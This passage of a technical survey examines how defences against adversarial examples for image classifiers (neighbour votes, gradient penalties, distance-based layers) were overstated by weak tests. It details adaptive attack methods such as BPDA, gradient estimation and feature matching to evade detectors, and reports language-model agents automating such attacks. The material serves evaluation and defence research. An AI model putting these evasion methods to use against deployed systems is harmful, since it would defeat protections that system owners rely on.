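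These results allow a rough correction of the DAEkNN ablation. The two adversarially trained networks have nearly the same robust accuracy without a vote (31.62 and 31.65 per cent). With Euclidean distance, DAEkNN's default, the vote over both blocks has 39.3 per cent accuracy under the ASK attack, compared with 46.66 per cent under plain PGD in the ablation. The vote's apparent gain over the network's own output therefore falls from about 15 points to about 8, and a vote over the third block alone gains less than one point. The set-ups may differ in details such as the number of neighbours, and nobody has run the ASK attack on the full DAEkNN, with its attacked copies.

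### Training against the ASK attack

The ASK defence adds this loss to adversarial training. At each step, the trainer makes one set of attacked images with ordinary PGD and another with the ASK attack, and trains the network on both. The table below gives CIFAR-10 accuracies at 8/255, with cosine similarity used for the votes. The first row gives the accuracy of the networks' own outputs under PGD, and the other rows give the accuracy of the votes under the ASK attack.

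| Classifier | Adversarial training | ASK defence |
|---|---|---|
| Network's own output | 31.65% | 40.36% |
| Vote, third block | 35.1% | 42.7% |
| Vote, fourth block | 36.7% | 43.6% |
| Vote, both blocks | 41.0% | 45.9% |

The extra training improves the network's own output by almost 9 points, more than it improves any of the votes. The best vote then adds only 5.5 points to the network's output, compared with 9.4 after ordinary adversarial training. So the ASK defence mainly produces better features, which an ordinary final layer can also use.

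This defence faced an attack designed for it, since training and testing used versions of the same loss. Raising the number of attack steps from 20 to 100 lowered accuracy on the fourth block only from 43.6 to 42.9 per cent. However, the baseline was weak, because its training budget was half the test budget. In the tests on ImageNet classes, which used Imagenette, the training budget was only a quarter of the test budget. There the vote over both blocks had 34.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 19.6 for the network's own output. The ASK defence raised these to 35.8 and 29.9 per cent, so it again helped the network's own output much more than the vote.

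On MNIST, by contrast, every vote over adversarially trained features in the 2020 tests was less robust than the adversarially trained network's own output. Those tests used ℓ2 attacks, so both results may be correct. But the 2020 attack also switches to new guides as it runs and starts from images of other classes, whereas the ASK attack uses a fixed set of reference images and starts near the original. I expect a stronger search would remove some of the remaining gain on CIFAR-10.

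### Removing overlap with the nearest other class

Later work uses neighbours during training and drops the search at test time. Singh, Subramanyam and colleagues (2025), in *Nearest Neighbor Projection Removal Adversarial Training*, argue that even adversarially trained networks give overlapping features to different classes. For each image in a batch, they find the image of another class with the closest output z*, and aim to remove the part of the image's own output z that points in the same direction. Their formula is

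z′ = z − λ · ( z·z* / ‖z‖₂² ) · z

This formula subtracts a multiple of z from z, so it changes only the length of z and does not remove its overlap with z*. If z = (3, 1), z* = (2, 2) and λ = 1, the formula gives (0.6, 0.2), which points in the same direction as z. Removing the overlap would give (1, −1), which is perpendicular to z*. With λ = 0.001, the value Singh and colleagues used, the formula shortens z by less than 0.1 per cent in this example.

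They also prove that the correction makes the final layer less sensitive, but the proof relies on this same shrinking. Since rescaling an image's scores does not change its predicted label, any benefit must come from how the rescaling affects training, unless the code differs from the formula.

The method builds on MART, a form of adversarial training that gives extra weight to misclassified images. The table shows ResNet-18 results at 8/255. Squeeze training, a rival method, penalises the difference between the most harmful and the most helpful small changes to an image.

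| Training | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack | SVHN, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 51.30% | 47.63% | 24.60% | 45.96% |
| TRADES | 52.76% | 49.37% | 24.71% | 49.51% |
| MART | 54.02% | 47.49% | 25.13% | 44.98% |
| Squeeze training | 54.62% | 50.50% | 25.61% | 50.54% |
| Singh and colleagues | 54.82% | 49.14% | 26.31% | 48.35% |

The method is more accurate than MART in every column. It has the highest accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10. Under AutoAttack, it is less accurate than both TRADES and squeeze training on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, but more accurate than both on CIFAR-100. Changing λ by a factor of 1,000 changed robust accuracy under PGD by less than 0.7 points, so the correction may contribute little to the gain.

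Singh and colleagues did not design an attack specifically for their method. This matters less than it does for DkNN, because their finished classifier is an ordinary network with usable gradients, and AutoAttack is well suited to testing it.

### Distance to a class centre

*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) keeps the distance comparison but replaces the stored images with one centre per class. An ordinary final layer multiplies the feature vector z by a weight vector for each class, whereas a distance-based layer picks the class whose centre is closest to z. In an ordinarily trained ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, the distance-based layer kept high accuracy under small APGD attacks that made the ordinary layer's accuracy collapse.

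Wang explains this by showing that, under certain assumptions, a change in the features usually alters an ordinary score by a larger fraction than it alters a distance. But a prediction depends on which score is highest, not on the relative change in any one of them. For two centres a and b,

‖z − a‖₂² − ‖z − b‖₂² = 2(b − a)·z + ‖a‖₂² − ‖b‖₂²

The right-hand side is linear in z, so the boundary between the two classes is flat, as it is with an ordinary layer. For any fixed centres, some ordinary layer with bias terms makes exactly the same predictions on every input, attacked or not, so changing the form of the layer can't by itself make a network robust. The difference must come from training, from the positions of the centres, or from attacks that work less well on distance scores. Wang acknowledges that the effect on the overall prediction is an open question.

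The full method computes each class centre by mixing the class's long-run average from training with the average of the test images in the current batch that the ordinary layer assigns to that class. The label of one image can therefore depend on the others in its batch. Wang added this layer to published adversarially trained networks, froze the rest of each network, and trained the new parts on attacked images.

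On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the robust accuracy of four networks rose by 1.6 to 5.6 points, while clean accuracy fell by 1.1 to 2.5 points. The strongest network's robust accuracy rose from 74.1 to 76.4 per cent. Gains were 0.4 to 1.8 points on CIFAR-100 and 1.5 to 2.7 points on ImageNet at 4/255. The full method raised the robust accuracy of a large Swin network on ImageNet from 58.3 to 60.6 per cent, whereas a plain distance-based layer lowered it to 55.1.

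Wang designed an attack for this defence. Grouping images by predicted class makes the output change abruptly, so gradients through the real model are unreliable. The attack instead builds adversarial examples against two stand-ins, the original final layer and a smoothed version of the new one, and tries them on the real model. Wang also ran Square Attack directly on the real model and reported the lowest accuracy across all these attacks.

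This is a much better test than DAEkNN received, but it may still favour the new layer. Wang ran the gradient attacks directly on the original networks but used stand-ins to attack the new ones, so some of the gain could come from adversarial examples that failed to transfer. To save computation, Wang used only a quarter of the CIFAR test images and ran 40 attack steps instead of 100. The smallest CIFAR-100 gain amounts to ten images out of 2,500.

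## How weak tests overstated these defences

Several of the gains in the preceding sections shrank under better attacks. The same has happened to many other kinds of defence, and the researchers who broke them recorded why the original tests had failed.

### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. The papers claimed that these defences withstood white-box attacks, but offered no proof. Seven of the defences relied on obfuscated gradients, the kind of gradient masking that results from a defence's design. New attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly, within the budgets the original papers set. The other two defences were forms of adversarial training, and the claims about them held up.

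The faults had three causes, and each has its own remedy:

- Some defences contain a step with no usable derivative, such as rounding. The attacker runs this step as normal in the forward pass and replaces it with a smooth approximation in the backward pass. Athalye and colleagues named this backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA).
- Some defences make random choices each time they run. The attacker averages the gradient over many runs.
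- Some defences process the image in a long internal loop, which makes gradients vanish or explode. The attacker describes the image with different variables, chosen so that the loop leaves it unchanged.

Thermometer encoding, one of the seven, turns each pixel value into a row of 0s and 1s. Combined with adversarial training, it had a reported accuracy of 80 per cent on CIFAR-10 at a budget of about 8/255. BPDA reduced this to 30 per cent, well below the 47 per cent of adversarial training alone. In the original tests, examples transferred from another model had lowered accuracy to 67 per cent. A working white-box attack should have done at least as well, so the higher figure of 80 per cent was a sign that the white-box attack was weak. The designers had also used this attack in training, so the network had learned to resist only that attack.

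### Thirteen defences with adaptive tests

Adaptive tests soon became normal. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues estimate that the share of new defences with such a test rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then chose thirteen recent defences from ICLR and two other leading conferences and circumvented every one, although almost all had already faced adaptive attacks. Most were no more robust than a baseline model. The designers of twelve acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the other team did not reply. Tramèr and colleagues picked the thirteen to illustrate different ideas, so the result is not a failure rate for defences in general.

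Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques to break these defences. Many designers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without considering how to adapt it to their own. Other designers' attacks failed because they were too complicated. One defence computed four loss terms for each class and rejected inputs with unusual scores, and its designers had attacked all of its parts together. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that only one of the four terms had much influence on the scores. They attacked that term and made the scores match those of a clean image to get past the rejection test, which reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 1 per cent.

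The attack's choice of loss also mattered. Another defence gives each class a fixed target point and picks the class whose target is closest to the network's output, much like the distance-based layers in the previous section. Attacks using the usual cross-entropy loss worked poorly against it, but an attack using the distances reduced accuracy to under 0.5 per cent at a budget of 0.031.

### Checks for a gradient penalty

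A penalised network is differentiable, so every standard attack will run on it, but the tester still has to show that the network's gradients lead towards adversarial examples.

The first requirement is an attack with many small steps and several random starts. If one run of PGD has a 20 per cent chance of finding an adversarial example for an image, ten independent runs have an 89 per cent chance of finding at least one. Testers should increase the number of steps until more steps make no difference, and Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000. They see no point in limiting the attacker's computing time, because a defence that takes ten times as long to attack is not more robust.

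Testers should also combine attacks image by image. Suppose one attack fools the classifier on the first half of the test images and another fools it on the second half. Reporting only the best single attack gives a robust accuracy of 50 per cent, but an attacker who can try both succeeds on every image, so the correct figure is zero.

At least one attack should use a loss that keeps a usable gradient when the network is confident, such as AutoAttack's difference of logits ratio loss.

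Gradient-free and transfer attacks can help show whether a network's gradients are misleading a white-box gradient attack. They use less information than the white-box attack, so they should do worse. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa, 2024) reports that an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 had an accuracy of 42 per cent under ordinary PGD and 53 per cent under a version that estimated the gradient from differences in the loss. If accuracy had been clearly lower under the estimated gradients, the true gradients would have been misleading. For a penalised network, the transferred examples should include some built on a second penalised network.

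Finally, accuracy should fall to zero as the budget grows. Athalye and colleagues list an attack success rate that stops rising with the budget as another symptom of masking. Some reported accuracies can be ruled out without any experiment. One of the thirteen defences, based on error-correcting codes, had a reported accuracy of nearly 40 per cent at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5. An attacker with that budget can turn every image the same grey, as in the earlier MNIST example, which limits any classifier to about 10 per cent on ten equally common classes. Tramèr and colleagues reduced the defence's accuracy to 5 per cent at a budget of 0.031, a sixteenth of the original.

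The Swin-B model trained on ImageNet with an input-gradient penalty passed the checks of this kind that its designers ran. Most of the earlier penalties were tested with only some of these checks.

### Checks for a neighbour vote

A vote among stored examples has no useful gradient, so the tester must build a differentiable approximation. With BPDA, the tester would run the real neighbour search in the forward pass and use a soft vote only to compute the gradient. Athalye and colleagues found that using the approximation in both passes made the attack useless against one defence and many times weaker against another. This may partly explain why the attack through a fully smoothed classifier made nearest neighbours look almost four times as robust as they were on MNIST digits.

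The tester can also estimate a gradient without designing a stand-in. Tramèr and colleagues did this for k-winners-take-all, a defence that sets all but the k largest activations in each layer to zero. Its output jumps when the set of largest activations changes, just as a vote jumps when the set of neighbours changes. They measured the loss at 20,000 slightly altered copies of the image and combined the results. A standard formula for such an estimate is

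g ≈ (1/(nσ)) · Σᵢ [ L(x + σuᵢ) − L(x) ] · uᵢ

where n is the number of copies, each uᵢ is a random draw from a normal distribution, and σ sets the size of the changes. To see why this helps, take a single input value and suppose that the loss jumps from 0 to 1 at a distance σ above it. The derivative at the input is zero. But about 16 per cent of the copies land beyond the jump, and the formula gives an average slope of 0.24/σ towards it.

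With gradients estimated from altered copies of each image, 100 steps of PGD reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained k-winners-take-all network from 50.0 to 0.16 per cent. The attack needed two million copies per image. The same approach should work against a nearest-neighbour classifier, although every copy would need its own neighbour search.

The attack's loss must also be consistent, which Tramèr and colleagues define as higher values always meaning a stronger attack. The average distance to all stored images of the correct class is not consistent for a nearest-neighbour classifier, because an attacker can raise it by moving the input farther from images that were already too distant to vote. Even an attack that finds the maximum might then leave the label unchanged. A better loss is the difference between the distances that decide the vote.

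Using several starting points matters more when attacking a nearest-neighbour classifier than an ordinary network, because random starts close to the original image may all fall in regions with the same vote. Sitawarin and Wagner's 2020 attack avoids this by also starting from images of other classes. If the size of the perturbation is limited, the attacker can first move each of these starts to the nearest permitted image.

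If a defence rejects suspicious inputs, the attack must also get past the rejection rule. Tramèr and colleagues often did this by matching features, as Papernot and McDaniel did in their attack on DkNN. The attacker alters an image so that its raw class scores, or the network's output at some other layer, match those of a clean image from another class. A detector has to accept most clean images, so an altered image with the same features as a clean one should also pass. Tramèr and colleagues used this method on a defence that adds noise to an input and rejects it if the scores change in an unusual way. Standard attacks produced images that were either too sensitive to noise or not sensitive enough. Matching the scores of clean images reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 17 per cent, and averaging over the defence's random noise reduced it to zero.

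Papernot and McDaniel matched only the first layer. A stronger test of credibility would match all the layers used in the vote and use a guide image with high credibility.

An attacker who knows nothing about a detector may still get past it by making the classifier misclassify an input with high confidence. Local intrinsic dimensionality, another of the nine methods from 2018, flags adversarial examples using an input's distances to its neighbours. Athalye and colleagues attacked only the underlying classifier, aiming for high confidence, and the detector missed the resulting images. Attacks that stop just across the decision boundary are therefore a poor test of any detector based on neighbours. DkNN did best against an attack of this kind.

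At each rejection threshold, the results should include the share of clean images that the defence rejects and the share of all attacked images that it accepts with a wrong label.

### Where AutoAttack falls short

AutoAttack cannot establish whether a neighbour vote is robust. Three of its four attacks follow the gradient, which is zero, so they make little or no progress. The fourth, Square Attack, makes random changes and keeps those that improve the class scores, but small changes often leave the vote counts unchanged, so it gets little guidance. None of the four is designed to achieve high credibility. A tester can run AutoAttack on the network that supplies the features, but this is only a transfer attack on the vote.

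RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack, avoids this problem by restricting entry. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, in *RobustBench* (2021), require that a model generally have non-zero gradients with respect to its input, always give the same output for the same image, and contain no optimisation loop. These rules exclude the three kinds of obfuscated gradient that Athalye and colleagues found, at least in their plainest forms. Defences that break the rules often make gradient attacks harder without becoming much more robust, and a fixed set of attacks cannot separate these two effects. A hard neighbour vote breaks the first rule and is excluded because AutoAttack would not measure its robustness reliably, whether or not it is weak.

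Boytsov and colleagues found that AutoAttack can also fail badly on fully differentiable models. They placed a small image-denoising network in front of a trained, frozen classifier and trained the denoiser on PGD examples for at most one pass through the data, with a tiny learning rate. The denoiser hardly changed the image, yet an ordinary ResNet-18 with the denoiser kept 88 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD with 50 steps and five starts. Square Attack reduced this to 1 per cent, and the model's true robust accuracy was zero.

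They then used classifiers that had already had adversarial training at 2/255. They also tested a random ensemble, which answers each query with one of three such models. These are the CIFAR-10 accuracies at 8/255, on 500 images:

| Model | Clean | AutoAttack's gradient attacks | With Square Attack added | Bypassing the front end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 95.2% | 92.4% | 41.0% | 15.2% |
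| Random ensemble | 94.4% | 92.4% | 90.8% | 18.2% |

The last column comes from an attack that ignores the front end, builds adversarial examples against the classifier alone, and then tests them on the whole model. For the ensemble, AutoAttack overstated robust accuracy by more than 70 points. Square Attack probably failed because it compares scores from one query to the next, and a different model may have produced each score. AutoAttack has a warning about random models, but Boytsov and colleagues found it easy to miss. The version recommended for these models contains only gradient attacks, so they added Square Attack.

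Three checks revealed the error. As the attacker's budget grew, the defended models' accuracy fell much more slowly than an adversarially trained network's, and it was still above zero at a budget of 1, which allows the attacker to replace the whole image. On single models, gradient-free attacks did much better than gradient-based ones. Bypassing the front end then removed most of the apparent robustness. Randomness alone did not explain the error, since AutoAttack worked well on random ensembles of three different adversarially trained networks without front ends.

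RobustBench would not accept the random ensemble, but the single model appears to meet all three entry rules. Full AutoAttack put the single model's accuracy under attack at 41.0 per cent, when it was actually at most 15.2 per cent. With a classifier trained at 8/255, AutoAttack reported 60.8 per cent when the accuracy was at most 43.6 per cent. AutoAttack can therefore be unreliable even when a model has a gradient. This matters for penalised networks because training alone can produce gradient masking.

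Croce and colleagues accept adaptive evaluations from outside for this reason, and the leaderboard uses the lowest accuracy anyone has found. These are some of its CIFAR-10 corrections:

| Defence | AutoAttack | Lowest known | What lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, largest network | 75.28% | 73.10% | Gradient attack with BPDA |
| Stable neural ODE | 71.28% | 64.20% | Examples transferred from the model it builds on |
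| k-winners-take-all | 18.50% | 7.40% | More restarts, mostly of Square Attack |

MeanSparse modifies an adversarially trained network by removing small variations in its features. It would rank first in the table if robustness were measured with AutoAttack, ahead of the original network. Under the adaptive attack, it ranks second and is slightly less robust than the original.

### The current results of adversarial training

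In April 2026, the highest robust accuracy on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was 73.71 per cent, with a clean accuracy of 93.68 per cent. The model, WideResNet-94-16, is a very large network adversarially trained with 300 million additional synthetic images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, from June 2026, still ranks it first.

LLR, the best of the curvature methods described earlier, was 69th with 52.84 per cent. Much of that gap comes from network size and extra images. But by 2022 adversarial training had reached 52.48 per cent with only a ResNet-18 and no extra data, so LLR's 2019 result is no longer impressive for a network of its size. *Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks*, a 2020 defence that also trains a network's input gradients, scored 0.26 per cent. The table contains no nearest-neighbour classifiers.

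In the leaderboard's published list from early 2025 for ImageNet at 4/255, an adversarially trained Swin-L, the large version of the Swin Transformer, ranks first with 59.68 per cent robust accuracy and 78.62 per cent clean accuracy. A Swin-L trained with the gradient penalty of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues ranks 13th. Its robust accuracy is 5.9 points lower, at 53.82 per cent, but its clean accuracy is slightly higher, at 79.36 per cent. Among networks of Swin-B size, the best adversarially trained one has 56.16 per cent robust accuracy and the penalised one has 51.56 per cent.

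The comparison includes clean accuracy because adversarial training lowers it. *VanillaBench* (2026) finds a substantial loss even when robust models are compared with ordinary ones of the same or similar architecture. A defence with slightly lower robust accuracy could still be useful if it avoided much of this loss. The fairest comparison for a neighbour vote is with the final layer of the same adversarially trained network, with each tested against the best attack designed for it.

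### Attacks built by language models

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences. A language-model agent might still automate them by reading each defence's code and designing an attack to suit it. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AutoAdvExBench*, using 51 real implementations of published defences and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. An agent succeeded if it reduced a defence's accuracy to less than half of what it was on clean inputs.

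Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke the most real defences, 11 of the 51 (21 per cent), and 13 of the 24 simplified ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the simplified ones (75 per cent), but only 13 per cent of the real ones. The cost was between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, depending on the model.

The agents worked in four stages, which show where they got stuck. These are the numbers of real defences for which Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed each stage:

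| Stage | Defences completed, of 51 |
|---|---|
| Run the defence on an image | 31 |
| Make it differentiable | 22 |
| Carry out a working FGSM attack | 13 |
| Carry out a working PGD attack | 11 |

Messy research code caused many of the agents' failures. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an early version of the TensorFlow library, because the agents kept calling functions that version lacks. Other failures came from gradient masking. In one case, the agent replaced a step that had no derivative with an invented gradient based on the sum of the pixels. When a defence's gradients existed but were misleading, the agent never found the right fix. An attack on a nearest-neighbour vote has to handle both missing and misleading gradients.

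These results are for models from early 2025. Carlini and colleagues pointed out that the share of tasks agents could solve in a software benchmark had risen from 4 to 55 per cent in under a year, and coding agents have improved greatly since. Current agents would probably break many more of the 51 defences.

*Auto-ART* (2026) automates an easier part of the work. Before the main tests, it screens a model for signs of gradient masking, such as a large gap between white-box and black-box results. It then attacks the model under several norms.

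Cheap agents would make it practical to attack every new defence at least once. A successful attack is easy to verify, since anyone can run the altered images through the classifier and measure how much they were changed. A failed attack is much weaker evidence that a defence works, because the agent may have missed the right approach. Partial success can also mislead. AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of Boytsov and colleagues' single model from 95.2 to 41.0 per cent, which counted as a break by the benchmark's standard, but the 41.0 per cent figure still overstated the model's accuracy under attack by almost 26 points.
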